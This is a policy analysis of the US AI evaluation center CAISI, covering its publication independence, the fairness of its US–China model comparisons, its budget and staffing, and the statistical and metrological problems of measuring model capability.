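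In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five Democratic senators argued that even justified restrictions on models do harm if companies and customers cannot predict them. They asked which agencies decide, how a company can challenge a decision, and whether independent experts can take part in benchmarking. Ten days later, Khanna asked why Burns and Fall had left and why CAISI could not publish its assessments, and set a deadline of September 1. In November, the Associated Press still got no answer to its specific questions about CAISI.

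Some people told the Associated Press that moving CAISI closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs. The British example partly supports this view. Transformer reports that UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and that the institute has far more staff and more influence across government than CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI have published model documentation that lists vulnerabilities UK AISI found, but Transformer found none credited to CAISI.

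Although an evaluator can have influence at the top of government without being controlled by it, critics of the American arrangement fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISI score. But the June halt shows that political officials can decide whether the public sees one, so selective publication is a reasonable worry.

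In FRTE, NIST keeps the photographs secret but publishes the error rates. CAISI could similarly withhold its test items, working exploits and unfixed flaws while publishing its methods and most scores. It could delay publishing results on dangerous capabilities until the developer had fixed what it found. A fixed maximum delay would be important, because a temporary hold could otherwise quietly become permanent.

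### Refereeing between American and Chinese models

Even an agency free to publish everything can have a stake in the result. According to NIST, CAISI's remit includes comparing American models with those of adversaries, guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, and helping to ensure American "dominance" of international standards. CAISI therefore has a conflict of interest, because it is responsible for promoting one side of the comparison it makes.

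The tone of some publications reflects this. In its summary of the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, NIST said the models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, although adoption reflects the market and is not a test result. The May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro went further and reduced the comparison to a single score for overall capability.

Much of CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 looks fair despite the loaded headline. CAISI ran the model on its own servers with the settings Z.ai recommends. It used Z.ai's prompt for the mathematics tests, without which scores were 5 to 10 percent lower, and reproduced two of the company's published results to check the installation. It also reported, in Z.ai's favor, that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release and that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it.

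The comparison becomes harder to check where it matters most. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disagreed, citing PortBench, a private test it had built, in which models rewrite programs in another language:

| Test | Access | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (programming) | Private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
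| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public programming test and 36 on the private one, PortBench. Contamination of the public test could explain part of the difference between these gaps, and so could PortBench being harder. Outsiders cannot check whether CAISI picked a task that American models happen to do well. CAISI ran the Chinese models itself but reached the American ones through cloud services, so its private tasks left its control only when it tested American models. Any leak would therefore most likely have helped the American side.

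The most useful remedy for suspicions of selective testing is to fix the suite in advance. Before a new model arrived, CAISI would announce the tests, their weights, the settings, the models for comparison and a date for publishing the result, whatever it turned out to be. For a private test, it could publish a hash of the files, which would later prove that nobody had swapped the questions. At present, the tests vary between models. GLM-5.2 got nine capability tests, while the estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability came from one benchmark, partly because of how the model was hosted. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) openly gives the estimate a wider margin of error for that reason. Fixing a suite would not help if the tests were slanted to begin with, so outsiders, preferably including some from countries without a leading developer, should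 help choose them.

Replication by outsiders addresses a different suspicion, that CAISI ran the tests badly or unfairly. Eight of the nine capability tests are public, and anyone with enough processors can run GLM-5.2 on them. Results for the American models are harder to replicate because CAISI tested versions with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot get. Official scores can also differ between publications. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, the test of exploit development, but the joint assessment with UK AISI gives it 24 percent. Different settings may explain this small difference, but a laboratory trying to reproduce the score would need to know which number to aim for.

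Working with UK AISI helps too, since a second government would have to go along with any manipulation. This may reassure a Chinese developer less, because it could reasonably see the two governments as allies. Z.ai also never entered CAISI's test. Face recognition developers signed an agreement before submitting their software, but CAISI can download an open-weight model without its developer accepting any rules. CAISI could easily give companies the right to a published reply, and to a rerun if they identify a real mistake.

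Hidden questions guard against cheating by developers, and error bars cover chance variation in the results, but neither addresses a conflict of interest or corrects a one-sided choice of tests. A bill in the House would write CAISI into law, which could make it harder for an administration to abolish the center. This would not make the center neutral between countries if the law also required it to promote American leadership. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, State or War because the Commerce Department's duty to promote growth may conflict with safety. A move to the Department of War might resolve that conflict, but few foreign developers would consider that department more neutral.

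## Budgets, pay and purchasing rules

NIST spent $11.2 million (in 2009 dollars) on TREC over 19 years. Congress allowed CAISI up to $10 million for 2026 alone. The congressman sponsoring the bill to make the center permanent considers even twice that amount "insufficient".

NIST could run the older tests cheaply because participants and other agencies paid most of the costs. An evaluator of frontier models has to pay for nearly everything itself, and it competes for staff with the companies whose models it tests.

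### What an evaluation costs

Specialists have to write the evaluation tasks, and timing other specialists on 50 long tasks can cost more than a million dollars. Running the model also takes skilled people. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, says evaluators must try out scaffolding and read through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

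IFP estimated what CAISI would need to do everything that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan asks of it. A limited center that ran basic evaluations would cost $26 million a year. An equipped one would cost up to $84 million:

| Work | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
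| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million |
| Support staff, overhead, contracts and computing | About $32 million |

IFP's estimate uses a salary of $195,200 for every employee, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8, a ratio based on NIST's budget, to get a full cost of about $350,000 per person. IFP then adds 10 percent for other overhead, and budgets 10 percent of that subtotal for contracts and 8 percent for computing.

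The cost per person looks about right. Under these rules, $10 million pays for about 22 people and $15 million for about 33, while CAISI's actual staff is 20 to 30, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026).

The computing share is less convincing. Eight percent of the base is about $5.7 million a year. CAISI has averaged about 24 evaluations a year, and if each one consisted of 200 tasks with five attempts per task, the money would allow about $240 per attempt. A larger share changes the budget as follows:

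| Computing as a share of the base | Computing per year | Total budget | Allowance per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 percent | $5.7 million | $84 million | $240 |
| 25 percent | $17.8 million | $96 million | $740 |
| 50 percent | $35.6 million | $114 million | $1,480 |

For comparison, ARC Prize's limit of $10,000 per test allows up to $83 for each short puzzle. A model can run for much longer on a job that would take a programmer a week than on a short puzzle, and testers also need trial runs to find good settings. Eight percent is therefore probably too low for a center that tests models on long tasks. But even at 50 percent, salaries would remain the larger expense.

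IFP also assumes that finished tests "can run for many years before needing major updates", which would free the engineers who built them to run evaluations. METR's experience suggests that tests last a year or two. In that case, CAISI would have to keep those engineers writing new tests and hire others to run them.

For measuring performance, the most important assumption in IFP's budget is that industry already tests general capabilities well. Neither version of the budget therefore includes many staff for these tests, and even $84 million would not buy a counterpart to FRTE for general-purpose models.

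A secure computing center would cost extra. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI with a facility that could keep out foreign intelligence services, so that the government could hold a developer's model weights or test models on nuclear secrets. It estimates that this facility would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The computer could be modest, with 128 to 512 processors.

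Even that would be large for classified computing. Mahmood writes that US Central Command acquired 28 NVIDIA H100 processors in 2025, and that its chief data officer called this a "really huge" amount of capacity for the Defense Department's classified networks. The 28 processors could hold two copies of a trillion-parameter model.

### CAISI's budget: $10 million, $15 million, $27 million or $28 million

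Published figures for CAISI's budget vary because they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The most that Congress set aside for fiscal 2026 |
| About $15 million | The same, plus half of a $10 million loan spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026 |
| $27 million | The president's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $28 million | NIST's own description of that request |

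The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies. As Federal Budget IQ quotes it, the 2026 appropriations agreement guaranteed NIST a minimum for AI research and measurement ("no less than" $55 million) but set only a maximum for CAISI's share of that money ("up to" $10 million).

The last two figures seem to differ because of bookkeeping. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the administration asked for $17 million more for AI at NIST, of which $16.053 million was for CAISI and the rest for adjustments to existing funding. Adding the $16.053 million to a base of about $11 million gives $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) appears to have credited the whole $17 million to CAISI.

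About $5 million of the increase would pay for researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models. The administration made this request in April, two months before officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports. The request also includes 34 new AI positions. If all of them went to CAISI, it would have 54 to 64 employees, close to the 59 that IFP's rules predict for $27 million.

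Congress has not settled CAISI's funding. On June 25, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 through 2032. An authorization permits spending, but a separate appropriations law has to provide the money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed $100 million and then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew the right amount. Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to a House rule that caps such bills at a level set by the appropriations committee.

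The House's spending bill would cut NIST's laboratory programs from $843.9 million to $725.4 million, according to Gates and Szakal. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026) was still a draft on November 12. The Republican summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion in total for NIST and no figure for CAISI. Agencies are funded by a stopgap law that expires on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

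Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, and two months later CAISI still doesn't know its budget. The loan ran only through fiscal 2026, so CAISI is probably back to about $10 million a year, the figure in the Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November.

The budget calendar is slow even when Congress acts on time. IFP notes that officials prepared the $27 million request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. NIST staff work on the fiscal 2028 request during 2026, but the money will arrive in October 2027 at the earliest. At METR's doubling time, the length of task that models can complete would grow 22-fold in the 16 months from June 2026 to October 2027.

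### How UK AISI compares

Transformer writes that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, while the Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. The two ratios are roughly consistent, because six times a CAISI budget of $15 million is $90 million and eight times a budget of $10 million is $80 million. UK AISI therefore spends around $80 million to $90 million a year. It also has more than three times CAISI's staff, which by Mahmood's count would mean at least 60 to 90 people.

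IFP's $84 million falls in the same range, but this is weak confirmation because IFP used UK AISI's staffing as a guide. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the British share of government spending. That figure reflects the size of the American budget more than the cost of testing models, which does not grow with the population.

### Pay, hiring and divestment

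The ordinary federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, and bonuses could raise an employee's total to at most $250,600. Mahmood puts median pay for software engineers in the AI industry above $500,000. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, new PhDs who join AI companies often get twice the $195,200 cap (about $390,000), and senior researchers at least five times the cap (about $976,000).

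Paying 100 engineers $500,000 each instead of $195,200 would add about $30 million a year, three times CAISI's appropriation. In an extreme case, Meta reportedly offered a single recruit as much as $1.5 billion, 150 times CAISI's annual appropriation.

Some people accept the lower pay, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI and is now CAISI's head of AI safety. The Federation of American Scientists observes that many leading industry researchers have looked for university jobs, despite much lower salaries, because they want more freedom in their research. CAISI can appeal to the same people only if it can publish its work.

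The pay cap has exceptions. NIST can pay some senior scientists above the ordinary scale, and the federal personnel office can approve "critical position pay" above $250,600. Agencies can use direct-hire authority for technical AI jobs through 2028, which lets them skip most of the usual procedures for ranking candidates. Mahmood says this makes choosing among applicants easier but does little to attract them. The House bill would limit how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the limit, then withdrew that amendment too.

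Recruits from industry also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. For an early employee of OpenAI or Anthropic, this may be a bigger sacrifice than the lower salary. But a testing agency has good reason to require it, since nobody should evaluate a model while owning part of its developer or a rival.

Conflicts of interest also affect Mahmood's proposal for a reserve of technologists who would work for the government up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. The reserve could bring in expertise quickly, but CAISI would have to keep an engineer from a frontier developer away from tests of that company's and its competitors' models, which are most of the tests CAISI needs help with.

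### Buying access from the company under test

In April 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported on how four large federal agencies buy AI. GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* (2026) summarizes the findings. Officials told GAO that they lacked experts who could define requirements and judge vendors' proposals, that purchasing took too long for a fast-moving technology, and that agencies could underestimate costs by leaving out cloud services and computing. CAISI is likely to face similar obstacles, but the report doesn't cover how long CAISI's purchases take because NIST was not one of the four agencies.

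The officials also had trouble deciding how to test AI before and after buying it. Good public evaluations would help with this, so CAISI's difficulties probably make it harder for other agencies to buy AI.

CAISI buys access to a closed model from the developer or one of its cloud partners. Unlike in FRTE, where no money changes hands, the evaluator pays the company it is evaluating for every question, at that company's prices. Free access would save money, but CAISI would depend on a favor that the company could withdraw. Paying the normal price is safer for neutrality, provided that the budget can cover an unexpectedly expensive model.

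The General Services Administration, one of the agencies in GAO's study, tested several AI products before awarding contracts for its USAi program, and it wrote clear limits on data ownership into those contracts. CAISI could use similar terms to restrict what a developer does with test questions, though it would still have no way to check compliance.

Security approval can cause further delay. Before a federal agency puts its data on a commercial cloud service, that service normally needs an authorization, often through a government-wide program called FedRAMP. A new model may appear on its developer's own service before it reaches an approved one. CAISI would then have to wait, get special permission or use only questions that are not sensitive.

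Tests involving people need other approvals. The Common Rule generally requires a review board to approve research on human subjects in advance, with exemptions for some low-risk studies. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that puts the same questions to ten or more members of the public usually needs clearance from the White House budget office, after comment periods of 60 and 30 days. The government gets at most 30 days of early access to a new model, so the comment periods alone last three times as long. NIST could avoid most of the delay by getting a standing questionnaire and pool of participants approved before a model arrives.

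### Ways around the rules

IFP considers about 70 percent of NIST's roughly $1.1 billion main research account flexible and suggests moving money within it. But the administration wants to cut that account to $729.2 million, and the account also funds the laboratories that run the face and search tests. Taking money from those laboratories to expand still unproven evaluations could damage ones that work. The Commerce Department's Nonrecurring Expenses Fund is a better source for one-time purchases such as a computing cluster.

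A bill called the EPIC Act would create a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit that could accept money from companies and philanthropies. The foundation could pay for fellowships and partnerships without waiting for Congress. It should not use developers' donations to pay for model tests, because NIST would lose the independence it gains by not charging vendors.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a national AI laboratory run by an outside organization under a long-term federal contract, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The operator could pay staff more than the government can. A small version might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Recent laboratories of this type took about 18 months to set up, and the new laboratory would still depend on regular appropriations from Congress.

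### Running evaluations or accrediting them

The government could instead buy evaluations from private organizations, or license them and leave the testing to them. Private organizations can pay market salaries, hire quickly and rent whatever computers they need. Transformer reports that a draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have CAISI license and oversee independent auditors. Frontier developers would have to use one of these auditors but would not have to follow its recommendations.

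Outside auditors would relieve CAISI of much of the cost of staff and computing. But if developers choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor that gives low marks may lose customers. The government could avoid this by assigning and paying the auditors itself, but then the appropriations and purchasing rules would apply again. It could also keep control of the hidden test questions and publish every score, while contractors do most of the work.

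The government would need its own experts under either arrangement. GAO's interviews suggest that agencies without them struggle even to specify what they want and compare bids. An accrediting agency would need people who could rerun part of an audit and recognize a bad test. That would take fewer staff than running every evaluation itself, perhaps closer to the roughly 57 people that IFP's rules imply for $26 million than to the 185 they imply for $84 million.

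## Measuring general capability without an agreed quantity to measure

An agency cannot recognize a bad test, or specify a good one, unless it knows what the test is supposed to measure. Metrology, the science of measurement, has a word for this: the measurand. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.3 measurand*, an entry in the International Vocabulary of Metrology, defines it as the "quantity intended to be measured". (JCGM is the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which eight international organizations run together.)

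To specify a measurand, a laboratory has to state the kind of quantity and the condition of the object being measured. In JCGM's example, the length of a steel rod is specified at 20 °C. In a room at 23 °C the rod is slightly longer, so the laboratory has to correct its measurement. For a one-meter rod of ordinary steel, the correction is about 0.035 millimeters, which matters to an engine maker but not to a carpenter. *On the Measurand Definition* (Mari, 2006) gives a similar example, the diameter of a drilled hole. "Diameter" is specific enough for rough work, but an imperfectly round hole has many diameters, so precise work requires saying which one.

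A laboratory can state its uncertainty only after it has specified the measurand, the quantity it intends to measure. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) defines measurement uncertainty as the doubt about the measurand's true value that remains after the measurement. Without a measurand there is no true value to doubt, so a margin such as "plus or minus two" has no meaning. JCGM calls the doubt that comes from a vague definition "definitional uncertainty" and treats it as the practical minimum uncertainty of any measurement. For example, a better laser cannot settle the diameter of an oval hole, because the hole has more than one diameter. NIST's own guide to uncertainty makes defining the measurand the first step.

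### A miss rate compared with "reasoning"

NIST's face recognition tests meet this standard easily:

| | Face matching | "Reasoning" |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of same-person pairs that the software rejects | No agreed definition |
| Test items | Pairs of mugshots | Puzzles, proofs, exam questions, legal problems |
| Conditions | Threshold that wrongly accepts one pair in 100,000 | The tester's choice of prompt, tools, reasoning effort and attempts |
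| Right answers | Police records of who each person is | Depends on the test |

Changing the threshold or type of photograph changes the quantity being measured, and NIST reports the new quantity separately. Suppose a language model scores 80 percent on a reasoning test, with a margin of error of two points. That margin may be accurate for that test, but it doesn't account for the possibility that another sensible test of reasoning would have given 55 percent. "General capability" is even harder to measure, because people also disagree about which abilities it includes and how much each should count.

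### How a test can miss its concept

Psychologists met this problem long ago, when they wanted to test things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They developed the idea of construct validity to judge such tests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies this idea to tests of language models, and its examples illustrate the main ways a test can fail.

A test can leave out part of the concept it is meant to measure. AIME, an American mathematics contest that many developers use as a benchmark, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score is therefore little evidence of skill at arithmetic with large numbers, which Bean and colleagues describe as a weakness of language models.

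A test can also require skills unrelated to the concept it is meant to measure. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required answers in a structured format such as JSON, so a correct answer could be marked wrong because of a missing bracket. JCGM describes a similar problem in physical measurement, in which a voltmeter draws enough current to lower the voltage of the battery it is measuring. An engineer can calculate the original voltage from the internal resistances. Evaluators have no comparable formula for formatting errors, but they can test formatting separately or let the model try again. Irrelevant factors can also raise scores. Researchers have found that results on mathematics problems correlate with how often the numbers in the problems appear in a model's training data.

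A test score may not predict how well a model works in practice. A model can pass a medical licensing exam, where each question supplies the relevant facts, and still do badly with a patient who leaves out an important symptom.

### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues, an Oxford-led team that included UK AISI staff, started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini screened out most of the irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those papers and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

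| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the concept they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Chose at least some items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Although 78.2 percent of the benchmarks had a definition, the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested, so only about 41 percent had one that was widely agreed.

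These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Even so, reviewer error could not plausibly turn 16 percent into a majority. The review also omits benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review.

The review counted what benchmark authors reported, and a test can be good even if nobody wrote down why. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) therefore goes too far when it cites the review to conclude that the lack of construct validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading". Bean and colleagues themselves found GSM8K "generally valid" for measuring performance on school mathematics. They objected to people treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

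### Borrowing from the social sciences

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, argue that evaluators of generative AI face the same task as political scientists who measure democracy or ideology. Both have to measure an abstract concept whose meaning people dispute. Wallach and colleagues adapt a framework from political science that has four levels. Applied to mathematical reasoning, it looks like this:

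1. The background concept is everything people mean by "mathematical reasoning".
2. The systematized concept is an explicit definition, including which observable signs count. These might be correct final answers, correct steps, or both.
3. The instruments are the problems, the answer key and the grading program.
4. The measurements are the scores.

In their view, AI researchers usually go straight from the background concept to the instruments. The MATH benchmark started from "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath started from AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. The two tests could rank the same models differently without either being wrong. If evaluators wrote down the definition as a separate step, teachers and mathematicians could argue about it without reading the grading code.

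Wallach and colleagues have heard the objection that current evaluations "kind of work and everyone uses them". They reply that this is no longer enough now that people use these systems in so many real settings. Their reply is strongest for concepts such as stereotyping, where the result depends almost entirely on the definition, and weaker for software repair, where people mostly agree that the repaired program should work. Their framework also leaves whoever applies it to decide how much validity is sufficient. They concede that this question has no definitive answer, though they want a higher standard for high-stakes uses. A government that published a league table would have to set that standard.

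### Accuracy on a list of questions and accuracy beyond it

Even with an agreed definition, a score of 65 percent can mean two different things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the benchmark's fixed list of questions, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all the similar questions that might have been on the list instead.

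Suppose a model attempts each of 100 questions ten times:

| Number of questions | Right answers in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| 50 | 10 |
| 30 | 5 |
| 20 | 0 |

The model's score is 65 percent. If the measurand is benchmark accuracy, the only source of doubt is luck in the attempts, and only the 30 questions with mixed results show any. The estimated variance of each one's average is about 0.028, so:

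standard error = √(30 × 0.028) ÷ 100 ≈ 0.009

If the measurand is generalized accuracy, luck in the choice of questions matters too. The variance of the 100 question scores is 0.154, so:

standard error = √(0.154 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.039

Multiplying each standard error by 1.96 gives the usual 95 percent interval:

| Measurand | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 65% | 63.2–66.8% |
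| Generalized accuracy | 65% | 57.3–72.7% |

Both intervals are correct, and both come from the same thousand answers. Unlimited attempts at the same questions would reduce the first interval to zero but would narrow the second only from 7.7 points either side to about 7.5. Halving the second would take about 400 questions instead of 100. A rival model that scored 70 percent with similar consistency would be clearly better on these 100 questions, but perhaps not on others like them.

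According to NIST's *New Report*, evaluators often report one accuracy figure without saying whether they mean benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. The common shortcut of dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n gives an interval that is valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy.

### The mixed model

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, a technique that other fields have used for years. A simple version for right-or-wrong answers is:

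ln( p ÷ (1 − p) ) = α + βᵢ + uⱼ, where uⱼ ~ N(0, σ²)

- p is the chance that language model i answers question j correctly. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1.
- α is the baseline, the log-odds that a reference model gets a question of typical difficulty right.
- βᵢ is how much better or worse model i is than the reference model. It is a "fixed effect", a separate number that the analyst estimates for each model.
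- uⱼ is how much easier or harder question j is than a typical one. It is a "random effect", which means that the analyst treats it as a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

The bell curve of question difficulty lets analysts draw conclusions about questions that are not in the test. If α + βᵢ = 1 and σ = 1.5, the model has a 73 percent chance of answering a typical question correctly. The chance falls to 38 percent for a question one standard deviation harder and rises to 92 percent for one that much easier. Averaging over the whole curve gives a generalized accuracy of about 67 percent. Benchmark accuracy is the average over only the questions in the test.

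Analysts can add further terms to account for related questions. *GSM-Symbolic* is a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template, using different names and numbers. Answers to variants of the same problem are not independent, so *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reanalyzes *GSM-Symbolic* results with one random effect per template. Fifty variants of each of 100 problems provide less information than 5,000 separate questions, and ignoring this could make the reported interval far too narrow.

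### What 22 models showed

Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 frontier models accessed through APIs. They used GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). The mixed model gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals.

It also found that chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond were particularly hard for the models, and that the difficulty labels question writers had assigned were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for models. Either different questions are hard for people and models, or the labels are a poor guide to difficulty even for people.

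Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard show that the same average score can reflect different patterns of error. Some models averaged about 83 percent both on word problems about tables of penguins and on deciding whether logical arguments were valid. They tended to get a given penguin problem consistently right or consistently wrong, but more often changed their answers to the logic questions between attempts. Repeated attempts would therefore help more with the logic questions, where a majority vote might correct an occasional mistake.

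The narrower intervals depend on the extra assumptions, including the bell curve, although the method provides some ways to check them. The idea of "similar" questions is a more serious difficulty, because there is no list of all graduate-level science questions to sample at random, as a pollster samples voters from a register. Bean and colleagues found that only about one benchmark in six used random selection at all. In practice, generalized accuracy often describes performance on questions that the same people might have written on another day. Reporting its interval is still better than treating the test as the whole subject, but the interval doesn't include uncertainty about what counts as scientific ability.

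### What NIST AI 800-2 asks for

CAISI's draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, deals with the choices before and around the statistics. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, and commenters on the draft describe what it asks evaluators to record:

- Before testing, evaluators state how they will use the result and what construct they want to measure. For each benchmark, they document whether it measures the construct directly or only serves as a proxy.
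- For the test itself, they set out the protocol, including prompts, reasoning effort, internet access and the number of trials per item.
- Afterwards, they report confidence intervals or standard errors, share details of the evaluation, and limit their claims to what the benchmark supports.

The comment period closed on March 31, 2026. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to the initial public draft in its guide, so NIST had probably not finished a final version by then. NIST does not plan to publish the comments, but some commenters have released theirs.

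Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft concentrates on accuracy and gives too little attention to reliability. Two AI agents can both succeed 70 percent of the time but differ in reliability. One always completes the same 70 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 30, so a company can avoid using it for those 30. The other has a 70 percent chance of success on every task, so its chance of completing any given task five times in a row is only about 17 percent (0.7⁵).

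The Princeton researchers want evaluators to measure consistency between runs, robustness to changes such as reworded instructions, whether an agent can predict its own failures, and how much damage the failures do. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability, as the researchers scored it, improved only slightly.

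Their case for repeated runs is convincing, and the mixed model's split between questions and attempts would make good use of the extra data. The claim about slow progress is less secure, since the researchers used only a few benchmarks and call their findings preliminary. Their overall score also combines consistency, robustness and predictability, so, as with "general capability", someone had to decide what to include and how much each part counts. Errors in the answer key can also distort the score. In τ-bench, a customer service test, some agents looked overconfident because the key marked their right answers wrong.

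### Fixing the conditions

A language model's score is incomplete without the prompt, the scaffolding and the token budget (the most text the model may produce while working), just as a measurement of the steel rod's length is incomplete without its temperature. Models are harder to measure because nobody knows a general rule for converting a score with 10,000 tokens into one with 100,000. The benefit of extra tokens differs between models and tasks, whereas physicists know how much steel expands, so a laboratory in a warm room can correct the rod's length to 20 °C.

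An evaluator therefore has to fix the test conditions and publish them. For example, the quantity to measure could be the chance that a named version of a model correctly answers a question drawn at random from a described pool, given a specified prompt, a Python tool, no internet access, at most 50,000 tokens and one attempt.

Any choice of budget favors some models over others. Models divide text into tokens differently, so equal token budgets do not give them equal amounts of text. Equal budgets in dollars or minutes are just as defensible and might produce a different ranking. If the aim is to find a model's best performance, the evaluator is measuring the highest score a team can get with a certain amount of effort, and has to report that effort.

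The wording of prompts needs different treatment, because performance on one exact wording is of little interest. In its draft, CAISI acknowledges that a statistical analysis may not account for variation due to prompt format. An evaluator could write 20 versions of the instructions, use them all and add a random effect for wording to the mixed model. The interval would probably be wider, and it would better reflect the uncertainty in the result.

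### Narrow quantities, latent abilities or effects in use

Researchers disagree about how a government should proceed while "general capability" has no agreed definition. One option is to measure only narrow capabilities. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out that researchers developed predictive benchmarks to move away from broad claims about general intelligence, and that more abstract conclusions need stronger evidence. Metrology offers a precedent in quantities that are defined by a standard method of measurement. A metal's hardness, for example, is the result of pressing a specified tip into it with a specified force. NIST accepts such quantities and requires the stated uncertainty to reflect how well the laboratory carried out the method.

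Narrowly defined measurements suit an agency like NIST because it can defend every number it publishes. However, such numbers are useful only to people who know what they imply in practice. Engineers have learned what a hardness value implies for wear and strength, but few people have comparable experience with benchmark scores. A buyer who receives 300 of them still has to guess how well the model will handle the office's correspondence.

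Another option is to treat ability as something hidden that many tests reflect imperfectly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from the latent factor model, which in its simplest form is:

score on a test = average for that test + loading × ability + error

A test's loading is how strongly its scores depend on the ability. If several mathematics benchmarks measure the same thing, their scores should rise and fall together across models, which psychologists call convergent validity. Their scores should be less closely related to scores on a different skill, such as translation, which is called discriminant validity. CAISI calculates its overall capability scores using item response theory, a related method.

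*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) hypothesizes that stable latent attributes exist, and would count a measurement model's predictive success as evidence for them. This is a fair test if the predictions concern tasks that were not used to build the model. Agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence, because larger models trained on more data tend to do better at everything. A common factor may therefore reflect the developer's budget more than any single ability. The factor also depends on which tests the analyst included, so if most of them are programming tasks, it will mainly reflect programming ability.

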